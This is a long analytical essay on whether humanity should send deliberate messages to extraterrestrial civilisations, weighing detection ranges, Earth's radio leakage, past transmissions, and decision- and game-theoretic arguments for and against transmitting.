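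These fractions are not the probability that astronomers would have found a signal. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the haystack gives full weight to regions where signals are very unlikely, and that high frequencies dominate it. The fractions also depend heavily on definitions. An earlier estimate, reported in *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), ranged from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether transmitters last for a hundred years or three billion.

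In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) reports on a search of more than 70,000 stars with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope. The search picked up about 100 million candidate signals, all from human technology. Margot concludes with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has a transmitter that always points at Earth and that the search could detect. To be detectable from 20,000 light years away, a transmitter would have to be at least 2,300 times as bright as the Arecibo radar, the most powerful that humans have built.

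A limit of one star in 16,000 still allows about six million transmitters in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The limit is also weaker if transmitters point at Earth only part of the time. If each did so for one day a year, as many as one star in 43 could have one.

The likelihood of 0.2 for the altruist in the first table was therefore much too low. Suppose an altruist has an 80 per cent chance of running a beacon, but astronomers have only a 1 per cent chance of noticing it. The likelihood of silence is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.992. The trader and the indifferent civilisation also have likelihoods above 0.99, so the silence hardly distinguishes between the three. If Earth's survival is not evidence either, the probability of each of the four types returns to about 0.25.

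The silence counts against the most optimistic expectations. Brin says it has ruled out the "gaudy" beacons that would broadcast helpful lessons to all newcomers. In *Shouting At the Cosmos*, though, he allows that it still leaves plenty of room for civilisations that transmit much more quietly.

### What a beacon costs

Altruists might have good reason to transmit in narrow beams, which are easy to miss. *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (Benford, Benford and Benford, 2008) works out the cheapest way for humans to build a beacon visible more than 1,000 light years away. It would cost about 4.1 billion dollars, half for two square kilometres of antenna and half for a 0.69-gigawatt transmitter. This is affordable only because the beam is very narrow. A beacon as bright in every direction at once would have to radiate 10^17 watts, about 5,000 times as much power as humanity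 uses.

A transmitter with a narrow beam has to divide its time between targets. The companion paper, *Searching for Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008), gives the example of a transmitter that sends a one-second pulse to each of 600 stars in turn and repeats the cycle every ten minutes. Signalling to each star costs 1/600 as much as it would with a dedicated transmitter. The signal is only about 25 times harder to detect, because a receiver's sensitivity improves with the square root of the time it spends collecting a signal, and the square root of 600 is about 25.

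A civilisation that controlled the output of a star could run the all-round beacon on less than a billionth of its power, so it might not care about the savings. Benford and colleagues reply that even altruists have other good causes to support, and that nearby altruists with almost unlimited resources could easily have made themselves obvious in the night sky. The silence is good evidence against rich, nearby altruists who are eager to be noticed, but weak evidence against thrifty ones.

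Brin suggests two other methods that would use few resources. An altruist could leave a probe near each planet with life to wait for somebody worth talking to, or send each planet a brief signal once a year or once every thousand years. Radio astronomers would probably miss such signals because, as Sheikh and colleagues note, no radio search watches the whole sky continuously.

The best-known candidate for a call of this kind is the Wow! signal, which a telescope in Ohio picked up for 72 seconds in 1977. The same observatory looked for it again over the next 22 years without success (Williams, 2026, *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX*). Some astronomers now think a star's radiation may have made a cold cloud of hydrogen flare up, but nobody has confirmed this.

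Even if we confirmed a beacon, its builders might not be altruists. Benford and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might build one out of pride, to ask for help, to win religious converts or to leave a memorial before it died out.

### Selection for quiet civilisations

Quiet civilisations might also be common because noisy ones have not survived. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) supposes that life has evolved fairly often, that species from different planets have met fairly often, and that these meetings have often destroyed or silenced one of the species. Evolution on a galactic scale would then have left mainly species that are hard to notice.

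Unlike the dark forest argument, this argument does not require anyone to work out that hiding is wise. Some species might survive because they "lack the wit, gumption, or interest" to advertise themselves. We could not then tell from a civilisation's silence whether it was kind, since altruists who broadcast would have died out along with everyone else who did.

Kent acknowledges a serious difficulty with his own explanation. A predator that takes over a conspicuous planet and silences it gives other predators a clue that something dangerous is there, and they may attack in turn. If fear of this deters predators, noisy species survive and the explanation fails. Kent answers that the hypothesis requires only that selection has made conspicuous species much rarer, so advertising need not always be fatal. In a mixed population, some species would attack anything they noticed, others would watch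 for attackers, and many would stay quiet.

Cautious species might even add to the pressure by destroying a noisy neighbour, because it could attract predators to the whole area. Kent answers the objection that Earth isn't worth conquering by suggesting that the attackers might be three bored students on holiday with borrowed laboratory equipment.

Even with these answers, Kent's argument assumes that inhabited planets are very hard to find unless their inhabitants give themselves away, but a predator could have found Earth by its oxygen. Selection would favour quiet species only if predators had poor telescopes or wanted only planets with technology. The argument also requires species to meet often, whereas an empty neighbourhood would explain the silence without any meetings. Kent claims only that no rival hypothesis is clearly more convincing, not that this one is probably true, and concludes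 that people should consider it before they transmit.

### Whether the others know something

Brin draws a similar warning from the silence. If other civilisations are advanced and altruistic but have chosen not to transmit, he asks whether "they are silent because they know something we don't know".

The warning is sound only if other civilisations exist and really are silent, which astronomers have not established. They must also have chosen silence because of a danger that applies to Earth too, not to save money or because they have no interest in anyone else.

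Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that transmitting is dangerous and every other civilisation knows it. If they do know this, the sky would certainly be silent. But if the sky would have a 95 per cent chance of seeming silent even without such a danger, the silence raises the probability from 10 per cent to only about 10.5 per cent.

The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who has sent several messages, draws the opposite conclusion from the same silence. Brin reports that Zaitsev considers the silent civilisations cowards whom humanity should coax into speaking. His view assumes just as much about their motives. They might instead be quiet because each is waiting for another to speak first.

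### Who would hear a message

Kent argues that the decision to send a message should depend on how likely the recipients are to do harm, given that somebody has received it. If nobody is there, the message does no good or harm. The chance that somebody is there therefore affects the size of the expected benefit and the expected harm, but not which is larger.

A civilisation can hear a message only if it is listening with a large enough receiver, which takes some interest in others, so the civilisations that hear one are not a random sample. Altruists might listen for anyone who needs help, and traders for customers. Predators that want what only a technological species can supply would listen for prey, and frightened civilisations for future rivals. Indifferent civilisations would have little reason to listen.

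A civilisation's motive would also affect whether it replied. Altruists and traders would often want to answer. A predator or a frightened civilisation would usually do better to say nothing, although it might send a friendly reply to learn more about its target.

The next table starts from the posteriors in the first one. The chances of hearing and replying are again invented.

| Type | Before the message | Chance of hearing | Share of those who hear | Chance of replying | Share of those who reply |
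|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Altruist | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Trader | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Indifferent | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Indifferent civilisations make up almost half of all civilisations, but only 7 per cent of those that would hear a message. A sender can therefore take little comfort from the silence, even if it suggests that most civilisations would ignore Earth, because the message would reach mainly those that would not. If the silence is such poor evidence that we treat the four types as equally common, predators and altruists each make up 34 per cent of those that would hear.

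Predators make up 45 per cent of the listeners in the table but only 19 per cent of those who reply, because they are much less likely to reply than altruists or traders. If Earth received several friendly answers, people might therefore conclude that the galaxy was safer than it is.

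## Whether a deliberate signal makes Earth more visible

A listener's motives matter for METI only if a message changes what the listener knows about Earth. Many supporters of METI say it is too late to hide, because oxygen has marked Earth as a living planet for more than a billion years and human radio has leaked into space for about a century. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, describes their conclusion that any advanced civilisation should have detected humanity by now and that any harm it could do should already have happened. Vakoch likewise concludes that hiding is futile. Brin and Michaud reply that if everybody had already noticed Earth, sending messages would be pointless.

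A distant observer might learn that Earth has life, that it has technology, or that somebody here wants to talk. Each can be detected from a different distance.

### Signs of life

Oxygen began to build up in Earth's air about 2.4 billion years ago, according to *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013). Light carrying evidence of this oxygen has since crossed the galaxy, so an observer needs only a powerful enough telescope to detect it. NASA plans a space telescope with a mirror about 6 metres across to look for gases such as oxygen on planets up to tens of light years away, and a civilisation with a larger telescope could do this from farther away. Observers in about half of one per cent of the sky can also see Earth pass in front of the Sun, which makes it easier to find. Vidal and colleagues note that these observers might have detected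 life here billions of years ago.

Anyone looking for a living planet has therefore had plenty of time to find Earth. But for nearly all of that time nobody here could have built a radio, so an observer can't tell from oxygen whether Earth has anyone to trade with, teach or fear.

### Signs of technology

*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away astronomers could detect present-day Earth using instruments that humans have or are planning. Four of the ranges below come from that paper. The range for NASA's Deep Space Network, the dishes that communicate with distant spacecraft, comes from *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025). The range for airport radar comes from the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth*.

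| Sign of technology | Receiver | Range in light years |
|---|---|---|
| City lights | 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | 0.04 |
| Mobile-phone masts | 197 linked radio dishes, 1 hour | 4 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, at its 1980 peak | 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | 5.7 |
| Typical Deep Space Network transmission | 100-metre radio dish, half an hour | 23 |
| Airport radars combined | 100-metre radio dish | 200 |
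| Planetary radar | 197 linked radio dishes, 1 hour | 12,000 |

Planetary radar is a powerful beam that astronomers bounce off asteroids and planets. The radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico stopped working when its dish collapsed in 2020.

All the radio ranges increase in proportion to the square root of the receiver's area. Shostak has said that anyone within a few hundred light years could find signs of human technology with an antenna the size of Chicago. This seems about right, because Chicago covers some 600 square kilometres, about 18,000 times the area of the 197 dishes, which would raise the range for phone masts from 4 light years to more than 500. Such an antenna would cost about 1.4 trillion dollars at the price per square metre used by Billingham and Benford (2011) in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, and a civilisation far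 richer than humanity might well spend that much. Their objection that it would cost 60 trillion dollars relies on an area for Chicago about forty times larger than the real one.

The airport figure, a combined signal of 2 × 10^15 watts, is less certain. It comes from preliminary results that University of Manchester researchers presented in July 2025. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (Garrett, 2026), by one of those researchers, gives a much lower estimate of Earth's leakage, about 400 watts per hertz of bandwidth from phones and radars combined. At that level, 2 × 10^15 watts would have to be spread across 5,000 gigahertz, far more than radars use. The larger figure may therefore describe radar beams or pulses at their strongest, and the smaller one an average.

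That average would be hard to detect. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) calculates that a recent survey with the Very Large Array, a group of radio dishes in New Mexico, could typically detect it from only about a quarter of a light year away. Garrett proposes observations of about a thousand hours with larger arrays, which could detect a planet like Earth from about 10 light years away and one leaking a thousand times as much from more than 300 light years away.

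Older estimates focused on television. Billingham and Benford calculated that a large dish at the nearest star could not pick up television signals, while Haqq-Misra and colleagues thought a square kilometre of antenna could detect a station from 50 light years away. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because, as *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023) notes, powerful television transmitters are no longer a major source of leakage. Phones and wireless internet have added many weak signals spread over wide bands, which are harder to detect from far away.

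### Where the strongest beams go

The Deep Space Network sends narrow beams, so its visibility depends on direction. Fan and colleagues mapped twenty years of its transmissions and found that about 79 per cent of the transmission time went to within 5 degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit. Less than 3 per cent of the sky outside that band ever received a beam. An observer who saw Mars line up with Earth had a 77 per cent chance of being in a beam at that moment, because the network transmits so often to spacecraft at Mars. Even within the strip of sky from which an observer could see Earth pass in front of the Sun, an average spot received only about 13 minutes of transmission a year.

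Sheikh and colleagues give a range of 65 light years for the network's most powerful transmitter, but this seems to be based on an error. They say its beam looks as bright as a 965-megawatt transmitter radiating equally in all directions. Fan and colleagues' figures imply an equivalent of about 420 gigawatts for a transmitter with only a twentieth of the power. If "megawatts" should be "gigawatts", the range becomes about 2,000 light years. The 23 light years in the table is much shorter than this mainly because Fan and colleagues assume the signal is spread over 1,000 hertz, while Sheikh and colleagues assume 0.01 hertz.

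### What people have sent

Some histories of METI begin in 1962, when Soviet scientists bounced three words in Morse code off Venus. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) says this was a radar test and not strictly an attempt at communication. The table lists the main deliberate messages since then. Most of its dates and distances come from *List of interstellar radio messages*.

| Sent | Target | Distance in light years | Arrival |
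|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, Arecibo message | Star cluster M13 | 25,000 | about 27,000 |
| 1983, message to Altair | Altair | 17 | 2000 |
| 1999, first Cosmic Call, from Evpatoria in Crimea | Four stars | 52 to 69 | 2051 to 2068 |
| 2003, second Cosmic Call, from Evpatoria | Five stars | 33 to 46 | 2036 to 2049 |
| 2008, A Message From Earth, from Evpatoria | Gliese 581 | 20 | 2029 |
| 2017 and 2018, Sónar Calling, from Tromsø in Norway | Luyten's Star | 12 | 2030 and 2031 |

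Of these, only the 1983 message has had time to reach its target. A reply could have arrived from about 2017 onwards, but nobody has reported one.

James Benford, a physicist who works on high-power microwaves, analysed the first Cosmic Call with Billingham. Zaitsev had sent it with a 70-metre dish and up to 150 kilowatts, partly at 100 bits a second. Billingham and Benford found that an identical dish could read the message from up to 3 light years away, and a receiver on the scale of the planned Square Kilometre Array from up to 19. All the target stars are farther away than that. A receiver could detect the signal from a greater distance by adding up its energy over several hours, but this would destroy the contents. With four hours of signal, the range would rise to 108 light years for the dish and 648 for the larger receiver.

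A civilisation at one of the target stars with equipment like ours might detect the transmission but be unable to read the greeting. To detect it, the civilisation would have to be watching the Sun at the right frequency while the signal was arriving. A civilisation with a much larger receiver could read the message, but it would be more likely to know about human technology already.

The Arecibo message was stronger but lasted less than three minutes and covered about 10 hertz. With those values, Sheikh and colleagues' formula implies that the same 197 dishes could detect the message from up to about 1,000 light years away. M13 is 25 times farther away, so a civilisation there would need a receiver more than 600 times as sensitive.

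Luyten's Star is a better test of whether a message can make Earth more visible. It lies more than 15 degrees from the plane of the planets, and the Deep Space Network seldom transmits that far from the plane. It is also too far away for the 197 dishes to detect phone masts. If the airport estimate is right, somebody there with equipment like ours could already have noticed human technology. If the estimate is wrong, the messages of 2017 and 2018 may have been the clearest evidence of human technology ever sent in that direction.

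### Messages and planetary radar

Zaitsev argued that planetary radar was much more likely than METI to reveal Earth, because astronomers had used it far more. On this view, anyone who wants to stop messages for safety should want to stop radar first.

The difference in use is large, though most radar signals cannot be detected from as far away as the table suggests. Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that Arecibo transmitted for about 2 per cent of the time, or 175 hours a year. But the radar often spread its signal over about 20 megahertz, and even a square-kilometre antenna could detect that from only about 5 light years away. The range of 12,000 light years applies to a very narrowband tone, which Billingham and Benford say Arecibo sent for only about an hour a year, though that is still about twenty times as long as the Arecibo message.

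Billingham and Benford reply that radar beams are aimed at asteroids, not at stars as messages are. They quote Zaitsev himself as calling the chance of radar reaching an inhabited zone "insignificantly small". They calculate that a beam covering a hundred-thousandth of the sky has a 2 per cent chance of pointing at one of the 2,000 suitable stars within 100 light years. They then divide this by the number of hours in a year and get about one in half a million.

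That is the chance that the beam is pointing at one of those stars at a given moment. The chance that it will ever point at one is much higher. If the yearly hour were split into sixty one-minute transmissions in random directions, the beam would cross about one of the 2,000 stars each year. Somebody there would have to be listening during the minute when the signal arrived, and would probably never detect it again. Astronomers on Earth usually dismiss a signal that does not repeat, and others might too.

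Radar has probably sent detectable signals towards more stars than deliberate messages have, but a message gives any civilisation near its target star a better chance of noticing Earth, especially if the senders repeat it. Radar also has other uses, such as tracking asteroids that might hit Earth, while only the value of contact could justify the risk of sending a message. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think the benefits of radio communication on Earth probably outweigh any danger from signals leaking into space.

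### An invitation to someone who already knows

Brin and Michaud's reply assumes that a message is useful only if it reveals Earth. According to Vidal and colleagues, Vakoch thinks a message could also serve as an invitation, which Baum and colleagues suggested some watchers may be waiting for. Haqq-Misra describes Vakoch's related argument that older civilisations may use radio less than we do, so the younger side has to signal first. Someone can consistently believe that Earth is already known and that an invitation might help, so the reply fails as a general objection to METI.

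The invitation has to be recognisable, however. A civilisation with a dish like Zaitsev's could tell that the first Cosmic Call came from technology, but could not make out the greeting. The beam's direction might suggest that the sender wanted attention, but Deep Space Network beams also pass over stars by accident.

A sender also cannot restrict an invitation to civilisations that already know about human technology. If 90 per cent of those able to hear a message had already noticed that technology, the message would still reveal it to the other 10 per cent. Vakoch's argument applies to the first group, and Brin and Michaud's concern about exposure applies to the second. Nobody knows how large either group is, because that depends on their receivers and on where Earth's beams have happened to point.

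Human radio signals have travelled only about 100 light years, so almost everyone in our galaxy, which is 100,000 light years across, has yet to receive any, unless they have a probe nearby. But a deliberate message would reach them after the leakage that left Earth before it, so a listener with a good enough receiver would already have had a chance to detect the older signals.

A ship sent in response to Earth's early signals could still be on its way, which undermines the claim that any harm should already have happened. An invitation might also change how a civilisation that already knew about humans behaves, possibly for the worse.

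Future messages could be much easier to notice than those sent so far. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that effective METI would require a commitment to transmit for at least hundreds or thousands of years. Such a programme, if it aimed strong, repeated signals at stars that Earth's radar and spacecraft beams rarely reach, would make human technology far more visible there than leakage does.

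## Deciding whether to transmit

Deciding whether to send a message would be fairly easy if humanity knew what the civilisations within range of its transmitters wanted. The table gives the policy that would make sense for each motive.

| Motive of the listeners | Send? | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Predation | No | Nothing |
| Fear of future rivals | No | Nothing, since a friendly greeting proves nothing |
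| Altruism | Yes | An invitation, with questions about the dangers humanity faces |
| Trade | Yes | A short, plain sample, with the rest held back |
| Indifference | Only if they might build or expand near Earth | A strong, repeated signal that somebody lives here |

An altruist that cared more about Earth's ecosystems than about humans would be an exception, and humans would do better not to transmit. The main difficulty is that some rows favour transmitting and others favour silence, and nobody knows which row applies.

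### Betting on an unknown listener

Suppose a message leads to contact with some civilisation. With invented figures, let there be a 0.3 chance that it is an altruist, whose help is worth 1 to humanity, and a 0.3 chance that it is a trader, whose information is worth 0.5. There is a 0.01 chance that it is hostile, out of either greed or fear, and inflicts a loss of L. Otherwise it is indifferent and nothing happens. The expected value of contact is then

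0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.01 × L = 0.45 − 0.01L

This is positive only if L is below 45. A good outcome is sixty times as likely as a bad one, but an attack could easily be more than 45 times as bad as an altruist's help would be good. If an attack meant extinction, then to break even the altruist's help would have to be worth as much as cutting humanity's risk of extinction by 2.2 percentage points, and the trader's information half as much. Counting future generations does not change this if the help also improves humanity's chance of survival, because future generations would then gain from the help as well as lose from the attack.

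The limit on L depends much more on the small chance of hostile contact than on the likely benefits. Doubling the altruist's chance to 0.6 raises the limit only from 45 to 75. Cutting the hostile chance to 0.001 raises it to 450, and increasing that chance to 0.1 lowers it to 4.5. We cannot determine from any evidence which of these figures is closest to the truth. The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If nine in ten hostile contacts would cause a loss of 10 and the tenth a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 109. That is above the limit of 45, so sending is not worth the risk even though humanity could bear most hostile contacts.

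If a message raises the chance of contact by k, it is worth k(0.45 − 0.01L). As in Kent's argument, if sending is free, k affects the size of this value but not whether it is positive. Suppose L is 20 and an altruist's help is worth a trillion dollars. Contact is then worth 250 billion dollars on average, and a message that raises the chance of contact by one in a million is worth sending only if it costs less than 250,000 dollars.

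Any help or harm would arrive long after we transmit. In the earlier example of a listener 50 light years away, advice could arrive after 100 years and a ship after 550. If we discount the future at 1 per cent a year, a loss in year 550 counts for only 1/88 as much as the same loss in year 100, and the limit on L rises from 45 to about 4,000. Discounting can make almost any danger in the distant future look acceptable, and many philosophers reject it for deaths because a death is no less bad for coming later. But anyone who refuses to discount the harm should not discount the lives an altruist's advice would save. If help and harm arrived at the same time, the discount would affect only how they compare with the cost of sending today.

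### Weak messages and strong ones

Haqq-Misra and colleagues give a more general formula for the value of METI:

p_d⟨M⟩Λ + M_M − M_C

Here p_d is the probability that somebody detects the signal, and ⟨M⟩ is the average value to humanity of the response. M_M covers benefits that need no reply, such as education or a record of human culture that might outlast humanity, and M_C is the cost. Λ is 1 if civilisations last long enough for contact to have any effect, and 0 otherwise. Suppose civilisations last 10,000 years. If there are 10 in the galaxy, the nearest is about 15,000 light years away and Λ is 0. If there are 10,000, the nearest is about 2,500 light years away and Λ is 1.

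Haqq-Misra and colleagues consider estimates of p_d and ⟨M⟩ guesswork, so they divide messages by strength instead. A message harder to detect than Earth's ordinary leakage does not make detection more likely, so they ignore the first term for such messages. These messages are cheap and may interest people in science, and they conclude that such transmissions should continue. For messages stronger than the leakage, the first term matters most, and they leave open whether to transmit. Lone Signal, a company that transmitted messages from the public, paid for the study, though Haqq-Misra and colleagues state that the work and conclusions are their own.

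If a weak message adds no danger because nobody new will detect it, as its defenders argue, it adds no chance of contact either, and its only value is what it does for people on Earth. The comparison also uses the total volume of space in which a signal is detectable, so it can miss a case like Luyten's Star, where even a fairly weak message may stand out.

### When nobody knows the odds

The chances in the example are invented, and nobody has better ones. One response is to average over the possibilities anyway. Someone who thought the chance of hostility was equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1 would use 0.0505, and sending would be worthwhile only if L was below about 9. This average is close to half the pessimistic figure, so anyone who takes a pessimistic estimate moderately seriously will usually decide against sending.

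Another response is to ignore how likely each outcome is and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. This rule doesn't settle whether to transmit, because the worst outcome of either choice is human extinction. Sending a signal could lead somebody to destroy humanity, while staying silent could mean that humanity dies in a catastrophe that advice from an older civilisation would have prevented. To break the tie, we would have to ask whether rescue or attack is more likely, which is the question the rule was supposed to avoid.

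The precautionary principle is less extreme. In its best-known form, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, it holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to METI, it would require the senders to show that transmitting is acceptably safe. This makes silence the default, which is reasonable if the danger from sending is at least as credible as the danger from never making contact, but the principle does not establish that it is. Haqq-Misra cites a 2014 paper in which Adam Korbitz also concluded that the principle is of limited use in defending a moratorium on METI.

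Haqq-Misra tries to prove that no research short of detecting a civilisation could settle whether contact would be good or bad. The proof relies on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no single program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. To prove that another problem is also unsolvable, one has to show that solving it would solve Turing's. Haqq-Misra argues the reverse, that solving Turing's problem would solve the one about contact. Turing's result also concerns infinite families of questions. For a single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is certain to be right, even if nobody knows which.

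The practical claim is more plausible than the proof. It is hard to see how anyone could observe a civilisation's motives before finding it. Astronomers might still learn how common inhabited planets are, which would help them estimate how many listeners there could be. Haqq-Misra concludes that humanity has to choose a policy based on assumptions, and describes three options.

"Precautionary malevolence" is the policy that nobody should transmit until SETI succeeds, on the assumption that contact would do harm on average. "Assumed benevolence" is the policy of expecting contact to do good and transmitting whenever the benefit justifies the expense. "Preliminary neutrality" is the policy of treating the average value of contact as zero, which would give governments no reason to fund or forbid METI. Private senders could continue until somebody detected a civilisation, and would then stop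 at once so the world could discuss what to do.

Neutrality requires a very precise assumption, even though it sounds modest. Not knowing whether a number is positive or negative is no reason to set it to zero. In the example, the average is zero only if L is exactly 45.

### If everyone only listens

Zaitsev's main argument for sending is that SETI cannot succeed if every civilisation listens and none transmits. *The SETI Paradox* multiplies the Drake equation's estimate of the number of detectable civilisations by the fraction of civilisations that deliberately send messages. Judging by humanity, that fraction is close to zero. Zaitsev counts about a hundred search programmes with a total observing time of several years, but only 37 hours of transmission. Those hours come from four projects, the last of which ended in 2003, listed in his *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*. *Rationale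 for METI* (Zaitsev, 2011) suggests that the sky may be silent because each civilisation's SETI leaders have frightened it out of transmitting.

The paradox is weaker than it looks. Cortellesi, who supports METI, points out that astronomers can also find a civilisation by its radio leakage, pollution or city lights. Searching is pointless only if every civilisation suppresses all of these, which would take far more effort than not sending messages. The silence would also end if a single civilisation within range chose to transmit. *Mutual detectability* argues that universal silence is unstable because some civilisations have more incentive to transmit than others. If civilisations able to conduct SETI are common, some can be expected to transmit.

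The paradox also gives Earth no reason to be the one that sends. A message from Earth cannot prompt another civilisation to transmit until it arrives, and any signal humanity hears in the next few decades left its source years ago. Zaitsev's argument works better as an appeal to fairness, since people who hope others will take a risk for their benefit should perhaps be willing to take it themselves. He describes the sender's purpose as almost missionary, to let others know they are not alone.

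Vakoch argued in 2011 that the younger side has to signal first, an argument that applies specifically to Earth. If older civilisations have largely given up radio, they neither leak signals nor send them, and SETI searches could continue for ever without success.

But a civilisation that has given up radio may not be listening to it either. There is also a good case for the older side to go first, because it has more power to spare, probably knows more about who else is out there, and has less to fear from whoever answers. If it has considered these reasons and stayed silent, it may not want to talk. Vakoch's argument applies only to a civilisation that would welcome a message and still monitors radio, but for some reason will not transmit first.

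### Sending and listening as a game

The biologist Harold de Vladar models the paradox in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (2012), where Earth and another civilisation each choose between only listening and also broadcasting. Broadcasting lowers a side's payoff by c. Detecting the other side is worth 1, and two-way communication is worth ρ, which is more than 1. If the other civilisation is belligerent and hears Earth without broadcasting itself, Earth also suffers a large loss, e. The table gives Earth's payoffs, and the other side's mirror them.

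| | Other only listens | Other also broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only listens | 0 | 1 + c |
| Earth broadcasts to a communicative civilisation | −c | ρ |
| Earth broadcasts to a belligerent civilisation | −c − e | ρ |

De Vladar concludes that two communicative civilisations can settle into either mutual silence or mutual broadcasting, since both are equilibria. With a belligerent civilisation, the choice becomes a prisoner's dilemma and silence is the only equilibrium.

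His payoffs do not quite support this contrast. When the other side broadcasts, Earth does better to broadcast too if ρ is greater than 1 + c, whichever kind of civilisation it faces. So unless ρ differs between them, either both games have two equilibria or neither does. The loss e changes how confident Earth has to be that the other side is broadcasting. With c at 0.1, ρ at 3 and e at 100, broadcasting is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 5 per cent for a communicative civilisation, or more than 98 per cent for a belligerent one.

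De Vladar then combines the games, because Earth does not know which kind of civilisation it faces. He finds that Earth should broadcast some of the time, at a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That frequency could be extremely small, but he thinks it still supports METI because there are so many stars to choose from. He advises against systematic broadcasting in every direction.

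Frequencies like these are a poor guide for a sender. In an equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each side's frequency is whatever leaves the other indifferent between its options. With the communicative payoffs above, each side would broadcast 5 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent if the cost of broadcasting doubled. De Vladar likewise finds that the frequency rises with the cost. Broadcasting rarely does not make any single message safer either. If a message to one star does more harm than good on average, messaging only one star in a million is still a mistake.

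The game also ends before anyone can reply, so Earth gets −c for broadcasting to a friendly civilisation that was only listening. The model therefore leaves out most of the possible benefit of METI, whose main purpose is to get a reply from such a civilisation.

The psychologists Ilan Fischer and Shacked Avrashi used a different game-theoretic model to ask what a first message should contain. Smith's *This is What Game Theory Tells Us About Messaging Aliens* reports their conclusion that it should say very little, because the less extraterrestrials know about humans, the more likely they are to assume that humans think as they do, and to cooperate.

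The ordinary prisoner's dilemma shows why assuming similarity could matter. In the version with Alice and Bob, suppose Alice believes Bob will make the same choice as her with probability s. Silence is then worth 3s to her and informing is worth s + 5(1 − s), so silence is better if s is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. But it is far from certain that strangers who know nothing about each other would assume they are alike. A frightened civilisation might take a very short message as a sign that the sender had something to hide.

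### What waiting is worth

Humanity can stay silent now and transmit later, but it cannot recall a message once it has sent one. Silence therefore has some extra value if humanity might learn something useful in the meantime.

In the earlier example, with L at 30, contact is worth 0.15 on average, so sending now has a higher expected value than not sending. If people could first find out what kind of civilisation it was, they would send only to altruists and traders, and the average would rise to 0.45. With a discount of 1 per cent a year, it would be worth waiting up to about 110 years to find out. Waiting 50 years would be better than sending now if there was at least a one-in-three chance of knowing by then. If there was no chance of learning anything, waiting would only delay the benefits.

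The case for waiting therefore depends on what people can expect to learn. If Haqq-Misra is right that only a detection would help, it depends on how likely SETI is to make one. Even without a detection, waiting would give astronomers time to use new telescopes to find out which nearby planets might have life, and Haqq-Misra expects the better list of targets to make METI cheaper. A delay of twenty or thirty years is also short compared with a signal's round trip to most stars.

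Gertz is one of the strongest critics of sending signals now. Cortellesi, who disagrees with him on almost everything, reports that Gertz accuses METI's supporters of a naive faith in kindly extraterrestrials and calls their transmissions "unauthorized" diplomacy. In his harshest comparison, Gertz likens a sender to someone who "cultures and releases anthrax". He and other critics also complain that METI is a poor experiment because the senders have no plan for receiving a reply.

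Cortellesi answers the last complaint fairly well. A reply would take decades to arrive, which leaves plenty of time to build receivers, and astronomers would know where to point them and when. His claim that every good argument against METI is also an argument against SETI is less convincing. Listening does not reveal the listener, and a person can reasonably want to know who is out there before deciding whether to speak to them. Haqq-Misra and Cortellesi both ask why anyone should search at all if humanity is not mature enough to reply. But finding another civilisation would be one of the most important discoveries in history even if nobody answered it.

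Cortellesi also accuses METI's opponents of hypocrisy, arguing that if they were really afraid, they would want to hide city lights and air pollution, and perhaps even the biosphere. But an easy precaution can be worth taking even if a more thorough one would be too disruptive. Somebody could consistently oppose interstellar messages and keep using radio, because people would lose very little by giving up the messages and an enormous amount by giving up radio.

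Gertz wants governments to make it a crime to deliberately send other stars signals stronger than a television broadcast. He would also stop radar astronomers from transmitting when their target passes in front of a star within 1,000 light years. Cortellesi calls this arbitrary and unenforceable. The radar rule could work if it covered only stars directly behind the target, but applying it to every star in the beam would shut planetary radar down. Billingham and Benford's count of nearby stars suggests around a million suitable ones within 1,000 light years, and the beam in their example would contain about ten of them wherever it pointed.

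### Who may decide

Several groups have the equipment to transmit, and each can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the problem that tends to arise in such cases the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning groups independently judge whether to do something that any one of them could do alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and it is also the group most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

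Suppose transmitting is a mistake, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. Wisian estimated that about a dozen facilities could exchange messages with another star. If a different group controlled each, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one would transmit. With fifty groups, the chance would be 92 per cent. If a majority of the dozen had to agree, the chance would fall to about one in two million. The real improvement would be smaller, since the groups would share much of their evidence and make many of the same mistakes.

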